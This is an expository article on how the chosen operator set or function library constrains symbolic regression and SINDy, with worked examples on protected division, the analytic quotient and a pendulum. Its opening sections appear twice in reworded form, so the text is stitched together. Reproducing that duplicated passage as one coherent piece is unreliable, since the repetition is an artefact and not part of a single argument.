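# How the chosen operators and function library limit the equations a machine can discover

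## What an equation-discovery program is given before it starts

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression starts from a formula with a fixed shape, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it, while symbolic regression looks for the shape and the numbers together. Given measurements of two electric charges, the distance between them and the force between them, a successful program returns Coulomb's law, $F = kq_1q_2/r^2$, with a value for $k$. Patrick Langley's program BACON rediscovered versions of Coulomb's law and of Galileo's law for the pendulum in the late 1970s, as Makke and Chawla recount in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2023).

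Before an equation-discovery program begins its search, a person chooses its vocabulary, which is either a set of operators, such as +, × and sin, or a list of ready-made terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$. The program can return only formulas that it can build from that vocabulary. This limit is easy to overlook because a program with the wrong vocabulary still returns a formula, and that formula often fits the data.

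### Growing formulas and picking terms

Most programs that build formulas out of operators store each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for $x^2 - \cos x$, the minus sign is at the top, with a squaring operation on one branch, a cosine on the other, and an $x$ at the end of each. Variables and constants are always the leaves, and operators are the nodes above them.

Genetic programming evolves a population of these trees. The program starts with random trees, measures how far each tree's predictions are from the data, and picks parents at random, favoring the trees with smaller errors. Crossover makes a child by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch from another. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

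Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The target is $x^2 + x + 1$, sampled at 21 points between −1 and 1, and the operators are +, −, × and ÷. The four random starting formulas are $x+1$, $x^2+1$, the constant 2, and $x$, with total errors of 7.7, 11.0, 17.98 and 28.7. In the next generation crossover takes $x \cdot x + 1$, cuts out one of the two multiplied $x$'s and grafts in the whole of $x+1$. The child is $x(x+1)+1$, which is the target, with an error of zero. (The example is contrived, as its writers say; real populations usually run to thousands, and nothing guarantees an exact answer.)

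Sparse regression starts with a list of terms called the function library. Suppose the library holds $1, x, x^2, x^3$ and the data come from $1 + 2x^3$. The program computes every term at every data point to make a table with one column per term, then looks for weights that make the columns add up to the measurements. The correct weights are 1, 0, 0 and 2. Plain least squares on noisy data would give all four columns some weight, so sparse regression adds a penalty or a cut-off that pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short formula. SINDy, a widely used method for finding differential equations, works this way.

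The two methods search different spaces. For an operator set, Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define the search space $\mathcal{F}$ as every function that one can form by composing the members of a set $\mathcal{P}$ of operators, variables and constants, including compositions of compositions. The task is then to find

$$f^\star = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{y}, f(\mathbf{x})),$$

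the member of $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest error $\mathcal{L}$ on the data. For a library of terms $h_1, \ldots, h_p$ the space is only the weighted sums

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \theta_1 h_1(\mathbf{x}) + \cdots + \theta_p h_p(\mathbf{x}).$$

A weighted sum of library terms cannot put one function inside another. Genetic programming can build $\exp(-0.3x)$ from exp, × and free constants, but a library that lists $\exp(x)$ cannot produce it, because each weight multiplies a whole term. The analyst would have to list $\exp(-0.3x)$ itself, which requires knowing the decay rate beforehand. In exchange, the library method replaces an open-ended search through expression trees with a calculation that gives the same answer every time.

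### Closure and sufficiency

Crossover can graft any branch anywhere, so every operator must accept whatever any other operator produces. This property is called closure. Types must be compatible, which they are if all operators take and return numbers. Operators must also handle failures such as division by zero. Programs usually use "protected" division, which returns 1 for any numerator when the divisor is 0. A formula in the program therefore differs slightly from the same formula on paper, and the difference matters if the data come near zero.

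The genetic programming runs in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) maintain closure by protecting the inverse near zero and clipping the exponential so that it cannot overflow. The nine operators are addition, multiplication, negation, inverse, sine, cosine, exponential, square and cube. This set omits subtraction and division but can still express both, since $x - y$ is $x$ plus the negation of $y$, and $x/y$ is $x$ times the inverse of $y$. Sparse regression does not need closure in this sense, because its terms are never inputs to one another.

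Sufficiency is the property that a vocabulary can express a solution to the problem. A few small sets show how it works.

A program given only $\{+, -, \times, 1, -1, x\}$ can build every polynomial with whole-number coefficients. For example, it can write $3x^2 - 2$ as $(1+1+1)\cdot x \cdot x - 1 - 1$. It cannot build anything else, not even $\tfrac{1}{2}x$, because adding, subtracting or multiplying two such polynomials always gives another. If it can also use arbitrary constants, it can build all polynomials. If it is given division instead, it can write $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ as $x/(1+1)$ and can build all rational functions, meaning one polynomial divided by another (here with whole-number coefficients).

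A program that can only add, subtract, multiply and divide can approximate the exponential $\exp(x)$ but cannot express it exactly. These operations produce ratios of polynomials, which grow no faster than some fixed power of $x$, while the exponential eventually outgrows every power. One approximation is $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6$. It is within about 0.05 of $\exp(x)$ between −1 and 1, but at $x = 5$ it gives 39, where the true value is 148.

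An operator left off the list can still be in the search space if the program can build it from the listed operators. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* reports a check of this kind from this year.

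## What an equation-discovery program is given before it starts

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression starts with a formula of fixed shape, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for both the shape and the numbers. Given measurements of two electric charges, the distance between them and the force between them, a successful program returns Coulomb's law, $F = kq_1q_2/r^2$, with a value for $k$. Patrick Langley's program BACON, written in the late 1970s, rediscovered versions of Coulomb's law and of Galileo's law for the pendulum, according to Makke and Chawla's *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2023).

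Before an equation-discovery program begins its search, a person chooses its vocabulary, which is either a set of operators, such as +, × and sin, or a list of ready-made terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$. The program can return only formulas that it can build from that vocabulary. This limit is easy to overlook because a program with the wrong vocabulary still returns a formula, and that formula often fits the data.

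### Growing formulas and picking terms

Most programs that build formulas from operators store each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for $x^2 - \cos x$, the minus sign is at the top, with a squaring operation on one branch and a cosine on the other, and each branch ends in an $x$. Variables and constants are always leaves, the nodes at the ends of branches, and operators are the nodes above them.

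Genetic programming evolves a population of these trees. The program starts with random trees, measures how closely each fits the data, and picks parents at random, favoring the trees that fit better. Crossover makes a child by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch from another. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The target is $x^2 + x + 1$ at 21 points between −1 and 1, and the operators are +, −, × and ÷. The four random starting formulas are $x+1$, $x^2+1$, the constant 2, and $x$, with total errors of 7.7, 11.0, 17.98 and 28.7. In the next generation crossover takes $x \cdot x + 1$, cuts out one of the two multiplied $x$'s and grafts in the whole of $x+1$. The child is $x(x+1)+1$, which is the target, with an error of zero. (They call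 the example contrived themselves. Real populations usually run to thousands, and nothing guarantees an exact answer.)

Sparse regression is given a list of candidate terms, called the function library. Suppose the library holds $1, x, x^2, x^3$ and the data come from $1 + 2x^3$. The program computes every term at every data point to make a table with one column per term, then looks for weights that make the columns add up to the measurements. The right weights here are 1, 0, 0 and 2. Plain least squares on noisy data would give all four columns some weight, so sparse regression adds a penalty or a cut-off that pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short formula. SINDy, a widely used method for finding differential equations, works this way.

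The two methods search different spaces. For an operator set, Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define the search space $\mathcal{F}$ as every function that one can form by composing the members of a set $\mathcal{P}$ of operators, variables and constants, including compositions of compositions. The task is then to find

$$f^\star = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{y}, f(\mathbf{x})),$$

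the member of $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest error $\mathcal{L}$ on the data. For a library of terms $h_1, \ldots, h_p$ the space holds only the weighted sums

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \theta_1 h_1(\mathbf{x}) + \cdots + \theta_p h_p(\mathbf{x}).$$

Genetic programming can build $\exp(-0.3x)$ from exp, × and free constants. A library method given $\exp(x)$ cannot, because it can only multiply each listed term by a weight, not change the constants inside the term. The analyst would have to list $\exp(-0.3x)$ itself, which requires knowing the decay rate beforehand. The advantage of the library method is that it replaces an open-ended search through expression trees with a calculation that gives the same answer every time.

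### Closure and sufficiency

Crossover can attach any branch anywhere, so every operator must accept whatever any other operator produces, a property called closure. Closure requires compatible types, which is guaranteed if all operators take and return numbers. It also requires handling failures such as division by zero, usually with "protected" division, which typically returns 1 whenever the divisor is 0, whatever the numerator. The program's formula therefore differs slightly from the same formula on paper, and the difference matters if the data come near zero.

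The genetic programming runs in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) are a recent example of closure. Their nine operators are addition, multiplication, negation, inverse, sine, cosine, exponential, square and cube. One safeguard protects the inverse near zero, and another clips the exponential. The set omits subtraction and division but can still express both, since $x - y$ is $x$ plus the negation of $y$, and $x/y$ is $x$ times the inverse of $y$. Sparse regression doesn't need closure in this sense, because its terms are never inputs to one another.

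A vocabulary is sufficient if it can express a solution to the problem. The vocabulary $\{+, -, \times, 1, -1, x\}$ can express $3x^2 - 2$ as $(1+1+1)\cdot x \cdot x - 1 - 1$. It can express every other polynomial with integer coefficients too, but nothing else, because adding, subtracting or multiplying two such polynomials always gives another. For example, it can't express $\tfrac{1}{2}x$. Adding arbitrary constants lets the program express all polynomials. Adding division instead lets it express $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ as $x/(1+1)$, along with every other rational function that is a ratio of two polynomials with integer coefficients.

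A program given only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division cannot express the exponential $\exp(x)$ exactly. Combining $x$ and constants with these operations produces only ratios of polynomials, which grow no faster than some fixed power of $x$, while the exponential eventually outgrows every power. The program can only approximate it, for example with $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6$. This polynomial stays within about 0.05 of $\exp(x)$ between −1 and 1, but at $x = 5$ it gives 39, while the true value is 148.

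A missing operator leaves a gap in what the set can express only if no combination of the available pieces can produce the same term. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a neural network learned the energy of three interacting particles, and a symbolic search then looked for the formula behind it. The known formula divides by the cube of the product of the three distances, and the operator set included a cube and a reciprocal, which could have steered the search toward that formula. The researchers therefore repeated the search without the cube, and then without any one-argument operators. Both searches found the same structure, because repeated multiplication can produce a cube.

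It is hard to know in advance whether a vocabulary has such a gap. Poli and colleagues point out that one can guarantee a vocabulary is sufficient only when theory or earlier experience already shows that it is, which is seldom the case for someone looking for an unknown law. They advise adding a few extra operators, since these tend not to slow genetic programming much, although they sometimes bias the search in unexpected ways.

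### Three ways to miss the true equation

A program may return the wrong equation because its vocabulary cannot express the right one, because the search ran out of time or computation before finding it, or because the search found it but the rule that picks the final answer selected a different one. Each problem needs a different remedy, and it is rarely possible to tell from the returned formula alone which one occurred.

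A program's function library may be able to express an equation that its search rarely finds. *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) shows that one operation, $\mathrm{eml}(x,y) = \exp(x) - \ln(y)$, together with the constant 1, generates everything on a scientific calculator, from arithmetic and roots to the trigonometric functions. The exponential, for example, is $\mathrm{eml}(x,1)$, since $\ln 1 = 0$. A program given only this operator and the constant 1 can therefore express any formula built from those functions. But the formulas get long (the shortest version of $x + y$ takes 19 symbols), and long formulas are hard to find. Odrzywołek trained trees of this operator on data by gradient descent from random starting points. Every run recovered the target when the tree was two levels deep, about a quarter did at three or four levels, fewer than 1% at five,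 and none of 448 at six. When the runs started from the correct tree with random noise added, all of them returned to the right answer, even at depths five and six, so the trees could represent those targets even though searches from random starting points almost never found them.

Some of this difficulty comes from the problem itself, whatever program is used. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always found the best formula would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof needs only formulas built from variables and +. Suppose there is a single data point, at which the variables equal 6, 10 and 15 and the target equals 29. A perfect formula exists only if 29 is a sum of 6s, 10s and 15s, with repeats allowed. No such sum equals 29, though 6 + 10 + 15 equals 31.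 With many variables and large numbers, deciding whether such a sum exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

In practice the search budget runs out early. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) tested five symbolic regression programs on 1,000 secret formulas. PySR, a genetic programming system, recovered 29% of them, gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three recovered essentially none. On a separate set of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none of those with more than thirteen. Every program ran on its default settings, which normally include the operator set, so some of the misses on the 1,000 formulas may have happened because a program lacked a needed operator, not because its search failed.

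Regression can also fail when the library contains every true term. Makke and Chawla fitted twenty points from $x + x^2 + x^3 + \sin x$ with a fourteen-term library of powers up to $x^9$ plus sine, cosine, tangent, exponential and sigmoid. On new points, the fitted formula had an $R^2$ of −0.857. ($R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the data a formula accounts for. A perfect formula scores 1, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.) They attribute the failure to collinearity, meaning that several library terms behave alike between −1 and 1. The data had no noise, so the error probably came from rounding, which collinearity magnifies greatly. They used plain least squares, and a sparse method might have done better.

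The selection rule comes in because a search usually ends with many candidates. PySR, for instance, keeps a range of formulas that trade accuracy against length and then chooses one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$. Between $x = 100$ and $x = 110$ the first term rises by 2,100 and the logarithm by less than 0.1. With slight noise in the data, any rule that charges for extra symbols will take the shorter formula, even if the logarithm is real and scientifically the interesting part. (What counts as short depends in turn on the operator set.)

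The program also needs data that can distinguish the candidate equations. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, ran SINDy and PySR on a three-equation model of the atmosphere. Both did poorly when the simulated system had stopped changing, even when they were given only the true terms. Every sample was the same state, and many different combinations of the true terms give the same value at a single state.

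### Fit, recovery and extrapolation

A formula fits if its values match the data, including new data from the same range. Recovery is stricter because the formula must have the true form. A formula extrapolates if it still holds outside that range, where nobody took measurements.

A missing operator seldom spoils the fit, and the reason is a theorem of Karl Weierstrass from 1885. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded range, some polynomial stays as close to it as one likes. Makke and Chawla gave a library of powers up to $x^9$ the target $\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1$, which it cannot express, and got an $R^2$ of 0.999. The formula that came back was roughly

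$$-1 + 0.9x^2 - 0.5x^4 - 0.13x^6.$$

The exact series for the target begins $-1 + x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{8}x^6$, so the regression had approximated the function's first few terms reasonably well without finding a sine or cosine. New test points could not reveal this because they also lay between −1 and 1. Missing functions can sometimes cause a noticeable error, however. When the same researchers fitted $\cos(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ using only powers up to the fourth, on data from a bell-shaped distribution, the error was around 30%.

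Gallo and colleagues deleted every true term from SINDy's library. On two of five trajectories in which the system circled a small loop, the resulting equations still predicted held-out data with an $R^2$ of 1.00. But no run without the true terms scored above 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether an equation has the right terms with the right coefficients.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula as recovered if its difference from the true formula, or its ratio to it, is constant. This works in a benchmark, where the true formula is known, but a scientist with new data has to check how well the formula extrapolates instead. Their example is Newton's law of cooling, $T(t) = T_{\text{env}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{env}})e^{-kt}$, for an object that starts at temperature $T_0$ in a room at $T_{\text{env}}$. They fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of data. It was accurate over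 that period, but its later predictions fell below room temperature. The formula that PySR found extrapolated better.

Sometimes the data cover such a narrow range that collecting more within it doesn't help. Gallo and colleagues mention a body on a circular orbit. Gravity pulls with a force proportional to $1/r^2$ and a spring with a force proportional to $r$, but $r$ never changes on a circle, so with the right constant the two laws agree at every instant. A second orbit at a different height would distinguish them, because a spring gives every orbit the same period and gravity gives the higher orbit a longer one.

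## Genetic programming runs with different function sets

The user must make five decisions before a genetic programming run can start. John Koza, who pioneered the tree-based form of the method, and Riccardo Poli call these the preparatory steps in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*. The user chooses the terminals, which are the variables and constants that can sit at the leaves of a tree; the function set; a fitness measure, such as total error on the data; settings such as the population size; and a rule for when to stop and which formula to return. The terminals and functions define the search space, and the fitness measure defines success within it. Once the run starts, the user usually only decides whether to end it.

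Koza and Poli write that identifying the functions and terminals is "usually a straightforward process". Most of their examples come from engineering. The functions for a floor-mopping robot are moving, turning and swishing the mop. Circuits consist of transistors, capacitors and resistors, and the same set of components can be used for an amplifier, a filter or a voltage reference. In these cases the user knows which parts are available, and any design that works is a success. A scientist looking for an unknown law doesn't know which functions it contains, and a formula that fits the data may still be the wrong law.

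Poli, Langdon and McPhee work through a symbolic regression example by hand, with the target $x^2 + x + 1$. They choose addition, subtraction, multiplication and division because mathematical expressions typically include these. This set is sufficient for the target, which does not need division. But the same reasoning would have led them to the same set if the data had come from $\exp(x)$, and the run could then have returned only an approximation.

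Choosing a function set looks easier on test problems than it is, because whoever writes a test problem knows the target equation. In *Guidelines for defining benchmark problems in Genetic Programming*, Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues (2015) propose stricter rules partly because researchers commonly tailor function sets to the problem. *Towards Automatic Grammatical Evolution for Real-world Symbolic Regression* describes the choice of function set as a key decision that users get too little guidance on and largely leave to experts in the subject.

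### Adding functions to the set

An analyst who does not know which functions the law contains could include many of them, but this enlarges the search space. For short formulas, the increase can be counted. The formula $x(x+1)+1$, for example, takes seven symbols. If the leaves can be $x$ or a constant and the only operators are the four arithmetic ones, a seven-symbol tree has three operators and four leaves, which fit together in five shapes. That makes $5 \times 4^3 \times 2^4 = 5{,}120$ trees. Adding the exponential, logarithm, square root, sine and hyperbolic tangent raises the number of shapes to 51 and the number of trees to 282,370, about 55 times as many.

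A run does not take 55 times as long, because genetic programming doesn't try the trees one by one. If trees containing a sine fit badly, the program rarely picks them as parents, and sines become scarce in the population.

Kowaliw and Doursat (2016), in *Bias-variance decomposition in Genetic Programming*, compared function sets using a variant that stores each formula as a list of instructions instead of a tree. Their problems involved a bump-shaped surface called the Mexican hat, distances between points, telling apart two interlocked spirals, and handwritten digits. Each problem had a short set of four to seven functions, and there was also a long set of 18. They conclude that larger and more diverse sets are always preferable, because evolution easily eliminates harmful functions, while functions that suit the problem can help a great deal.

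Their measure was error, split into two parts. They ran the program 50 times, each time with a new training sample and a new random seed, and averaged the 50 predictions at each point to get $\hat f$. If $f^*$ is the true value and $f_k$ the prediction of run $k$, then

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k}(f_k - f^*)^2 = (\hat f - f^*)^2 + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k}(f_k - \hat f)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the bias, the error that the runs share, and the second is the variance, the disagreement between runs. Kowaliw and Doursat found some evidence against other researchers' suggestion that a smaller or simpler function set would give lower variance. They also found that most of the variance between runs came from the random starting population, not from the choice of training points.

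Neither term shows whether a run found the right formula. The Mexican hat is

$$f(a,b) = \left(1 - \frac{a^2+b^2}{4}\right)e^{-(a^2+b^2)/8}.$$

Neither set contains the exponential, but both contain a power function, and $e^{-u/8}$ equals $0.8825^u$ with the base rounded to four digits. The true form can therefore be written with either set using a single rounded constant. The three best formulas from a run with the long set had errors between 0.00004 and 0.0001. One is built from sines and cosines, one takes the logarithm of a maximum, and one uses a minimum. All three depend on $a^2 + b^2$, so the run did find that the surface is symmetric around its center. Kowaliw and Doursat rightly count them as highly successful regression solutions, but none of them recovers the true form.

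In the two-dimensional distance problem, by contrast, the short set's best inexact formulas looked very similar to the target. That set included subtraction, squaring and the square root, which are most of the operations in the distance formula. The two examples differ in the problem as well as in the set, so they can't show that the long set caused the odd formulas. They do suggest that a larger set gives the search more ways to fit a curve with a formula unlike the target, a drawback that error figures wouldn't reveal.

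The cleanest test of whether a result depends on the function set is to change the set and search again on the same data. The three-body study described earlier did this on one problem, and its result still held.

### Protected operators

Most function sets also contain operators that differ from the ones a scientist would write down, such as protected division. The logarithm and square root need similar protection because they have no real value for negative numbers. The number that a protected operator returns in place of an undefined value varies between programs.

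| Operation | Koza and Poli | Nicolau and colleagues | Kowaliw and Doursat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \div b$ | 1 if $b = 0$ | 1 if $b < 0.00001$ | 1 if $b$ is within 0.00001 of 0 |
| $\log a$ | not in the set | $a$ if $a \le 0$ | 1 if $a < 0.00001$ |
| $\sqrt{a}$ | not in the set | $a$ if $a < 0$ | root of the absolute value of $a$ |

Each of these patches adds unintended functions to the search space. For example, Koza and Poli's division returns 1 only when the divisor is exactly 0, so the expression $(x - x) \div (x - c)$ is 0 everywhere except at $x = c$, where it is 1. Multiplied by a constant and added to a formula, this expression can correct the formula at one data point without changing it anywhere else. With 21 data points, 21 such terms would bring the training error to zero whatever the true law was. A run is very unlikely to assemble all 21, which would take about 200 symbols,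 but the search space contains them. Ordinary arithmetic cannot produce any such term.

The division rule of Nicolau and colleagues, taken as printed, has a larger effect. It returns 1 for every negative divisor, so $6 \div (-2)$ gives 1. (They may have meant the absolute value of the divisor, which Kowaliw and Doursat use.) Under the printed rule, $(x - x) \div x$ is 1 for negative $x$ and 0 for positive $x$ above the cut-off, so it acts as a switch. A program can use this switch to join any two formulas at any point, although the function set lists only smooth-looking operations.

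The logarithm in the same study returns its input unchanged when the input is zero or negative. All inputs ranged from −5 to 5, so $\ln x_1$ meant $x_1$ for about half of the data. A reader who saw $2\ln x_1$ in the final formula could not tell, without the program's documentation, that it is a straight line for negative inputs and a logarithm for positive ones.

Koza's protected power function, defined in 1992, takes the absolute value of the base, so the cube of −2 comes out as 8 and a formula written as $x^3$ actually computes $|x|^3$. If the true law is an ordinary cube and the data include negative values, this function cannot produce it, and the program has to build $x \cdot x \cdot x$ by multiplication.

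### Error on training points and on new points

Nicolau and colleagues generated data from 21 known formulas and ran genetic programming 100 times on each version of each problem, with training sets of 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 points, with and without noise. They used the nine-function set counted above (arithmetic plus the exponential, logarithm, square root, sine and hyperbolic tangent) and checked the resulting models on 50,000 unused points. They did not compare function sets, but their runs show how badly a formula can do on new data even when the set can express the target.

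Their first target was

$$\frac{e^{-(x_1-1)^2}}{1.2+(x_2-2.5)^2},$$

which that set can write exactly. With 1,000 noise-free training points, the typical run had a mean squared error of 0.006 on the new points. Always guessing the average scored 0.013. With 50 training points the typical error was 0.023, worse than guessing, even though those runs had reduced their training error by more (about 81% from the starting population, against 59%). The middle half of the 100 runs spread over a range of 19.7, which means that at least a quarter of them had errors above 19, more than a thousand times worse than guessing. Two of the 100 formulas returned infinity for at least one new point. The exponential, which had no protection, is the likely source of the infinities, though Nicolau and colleagues do not trace them to an operator.

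Another target was $2 - 2.1\cos(9.8x_1)\sin(1.3x_5)$. The function set has no cosine, but $\cos(9.8x_1)$ equals $1 - 2\sin^2(4.9x_1)$, so this formula is in the search space too. The two best performers on it were a constant and a model from grammatical evolution, a relative of genetic programming that builds formulas by the rules of a grammar. The researchers found that this model was also a constant. The cosine goes through more than 15 full cycles over the range of the data, so a formula with a slightly wrong frequency scores hardly better than one with no cosine.

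Nicolau and Agapitos, two members of the same group, did vary the function set. They first took up the question in a two-page conference paper, *On the effect of function set to the generalisation of symbolic regression* (2018). In the larger study that followed, they tried different function sets on 43 symbolic regression problems, with very large test sets, in both tree-based genetic programming and grammatical evolution. Formulas evolved with Koza's protected division or protected power did worse on new data, and Nicolau and Agapitos recommend avoiding both operators. Holding back a moderately sized validation set to choose among the evolved formulas did not change this result.

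A validation set could miss the problem. For example, a run on $x^2 + x + 1$, using 21 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, might find the right formula plus one extra term, $0.001 \div (x - 0.35)$. At the nearest training points, 0.3 and 0.4, the size of this term is only 0.02. It adds about 0.085 to the total error over all 21 points, whereas the best random formula in the hand-worked example started at 7.7. At $x = 0.3501$, however, the term equals 10. Protected division does not prevent this, because the divisor, 0.0001, is larger than any of the cut-offs.

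The term exceeds 1 only within 0.001 of 0.35, a thousandth of the whole range. A validation set of 100 random points would miss that interval about nine times in ten. A test set of 50,000 would have around 50 points there.

The same calculation helps to reconcile this finding with the advice of Kowaliw and Doursat, whose long set included protected division and a protected power. Selection removes functions that increase error at the training points, but a narrow spike between those points adds almost no error there. Kowaliw and Doursat did test on a very large sample, but they also cut off every output outside a fixed range, which was −10 to 10 for the Mexican hat, so that singularities would not distort the statistics. That is reasonable for comparing the bias and variance of different settings, but it limits how much a spike can count against a function set. Their "always" therefore seems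 too strong. Extra functions are a fairly low-risk safeguard when they behave well between the data points, but protected division can produce spikes there.

These results count against Koza's view in his own beginner's example, written with Poli. They chose its function set, which contains protected division, because mathematical expressions typically include such functions. The target is a polynomial and does not need division. Few people would question including it, yet the choice had a consequence that took large test sets to measure. Engineering problems of the kind that fill their tutorial are not much affected, because the parts are known in advance and the builder can test the finished design.

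### Replacing division

One alternative to protected division is the analytic quotient,

$$\mathrm{AQ}(x, y) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1+y^2}}.$$

The number under the root in the analytic quotient is never less than 1, so the operator never fails and its result is never larger in size than $x$. With this operator, the extra term in the example above can't exceed 0.001. Nicolau and Agapitos found that the analytic quotient did about as well as sine on average, and that a set with both improved the fit to the training data and the error on new data. Sine's output is also bounded, which may partly explain these results.

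This is good advice for prediction within the range of the data, but it has a drawback for recovering the underlying equation, because the analytic quotient is not division. For 6 and 2 it gives 2.68 instead of 3, and for 6 and −2 it gives 2.68 instead of −3. Replacing division with the analytic quotient in the function set may make it impossible to express a law that contains division.

Coulomb's law, in which force varies as $1/r^2$, is a convenient test. A function set of addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and the analytic quotient, along with any constants, cannot produce a formula that equals $1/r^2$ on any interval of $r$, however long the search runs. Every formula $g(r)$ built from this set is finite at $r = 0$. These formulas are also analytic, a strong form of smoothness which implies that two of them that agree on any interval, however short, agree everywhere. If $g(r)$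 equaled $1/r^2$ on some interval, then $r^2 g(r)$ would equal 1 on that interval, and so everywhere, but it equals 0 at $r = 0$.

The program can still closely approximate the inverse-square law. The formula $\mathrm{AQ}(100, 100r^2)$ gives 3.997 at $r = 0.5$, where the true value is 4, and 0.99995 at $r = 1$. If the measurements were slightly noisy and all fell between those distances, nobody could distinguish the formula from the true law by its errors. At $r = 0.05$, however, it gives 97 instead of 400. An analyst who knew how the operator worked might see the pattern and refit with ordinary division, but one who took the formula at face value would conclude that the force levels off at short distances.

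## A pendulum fitted with a library that lacks the sine

Sparse regression can miss a law in the same way as genetic programming without division, but its mistakes are easier to predict. Two genetic programming runs on the same data may return different wrong formulas, whereas SINDy only computes weights for a fixed list of terms. If the list lacks a term of the true equation, ordinary algebra is enough to predict the weights of the other terms. For a swinging pendulum, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

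### How SINDy works

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy for systems that change over time. They describe a system by its state, a short list of numbers such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and assume that the state determines its own rate of change:

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}).$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the unknown function. One of their main tests is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

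$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

SINDy tries to find these equations from a record of $x$, $y$ and $z$ in four steps.

1. Record the state at many moments and stack the records as the rows of a table $\mathbf{X}$. For the Lorenz test, the table has about 100,000 rows and three columns.
2. Measure or estimate the rate of change of each variable at each moment. These numbers form a second table, $\dot{\mathbf{X}}$, of the same size.
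3. Choose a function library and compute its terms for every row, which gives the library matrix $\mathbf{\Theta}$. The Lorenz library held every product of $x$, $y$ and $z$ up to the fifth degree, which makes 56 columns.
4. Look for a table of weights $\mathbf{\Xi}$, mostly zeros, that satisfies $\dot{\mathbf{X}} = \mathbf{\Theta}\mathbf{\Xi}$ as nearly as possible. Each column of $\mathbf{\Xi}$ is the equation for one variable. The Lorenz test has 168 weights, and only seven of them should differ from zero.

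For the last step, Brunton and colleagues use repeated least squares with a cut-off $\lambda$. The program fits the weights by least squares, sets every weight smaller than $\lambda$ to zero, and refits the remaining terms. Their code repeats this ten times. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter equation, and they suggest choosing it by testing on held-out data to find where extra terms stop improving accuracy much. On the Lorenz data, the method found the seven correct terms, with weights within 0.03% of the true ones. With moderate noise added to the rates of change, it still found the correct terms and estimated the weight whose true value is 28 as 27.998.

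Estimating the rates of change is often the hardest step with real data. Kaheman, Brunton and Kutz (2020), in *Automatic Differentiation to Simultaneously Identify Nonlinear Dynamics and Extract Noise Probability Distributions*, point out that differentiating noisy measurements magnifies the noise by a factor of about one over the time step, and that the noise also distorts the columns of the library matrix. If only a pendulum's angle is measured, finding its acceleration takes two differentiations. If the angle readings are off by 0.001 radians and come every 0.01 seconds, the simplest estimate of the acceleration is off by about 24 radians per second squared, while the accelerations in the example below never exceed 1. Analysts therefore smooth the data first or use methods that avoid differentiation. With one exception, the pendulum calculations below assume perfect accelerations, so that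 the library causes all of the error.

### Choosing the library

The library is an assumption about the form of the governing equations, because any equation SINDy returns is a weighted sum of the library's entries. Brunton and colleagues write that there is "tremendous freedom of choice" in building the library, yet they describe SINDy as assuming nothing about the equations' form except that they have few terms.

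Brunton and colleagues are more cautious in the supplement to the 2016 journal version of the paper. They call the choice of library and measurement coordinates a significant outstanding issue and write that "there is no simple solution to this challenge". They hope that scientists usually know something about the physics that can guide the choice.

They were right to mention coordinates along with the library, as the pendulum shows. Let $\theta$ be the angle from hanging straight down, in radians, and $\omega$ the speed at which it changes. With a suitable unit of time, a frictionless pendulum obeys

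$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -\sin\theta.$$

No polynomial library can express the second equation. But suppose that a camera records the bob's sideways position $s = \sin\theta$ and the quantity $c = \cos\theta$ instead of the angle. The equations become

$$\dot{s} = c\,\omega, \qquad \dot{c} = -s\,\omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -s,$$

and a library of products up to the second degree contains every term. The pendulum is the same, and whether the library has a coverage gap depends on what the instrument measures.

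Libraries typically include trigonometric terms along with polynomials, according to *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder*. But a user who keeps the default library in PySINDy, a widely used software package for the method, gets only polynomials. Adding $\sin\theta$ to the library is enough only if the angle is in radians. If the instrument records degrees, the law contains $\sin(0.01745\,\theta)$, and a library that lists $\sin\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ does not contain that term.

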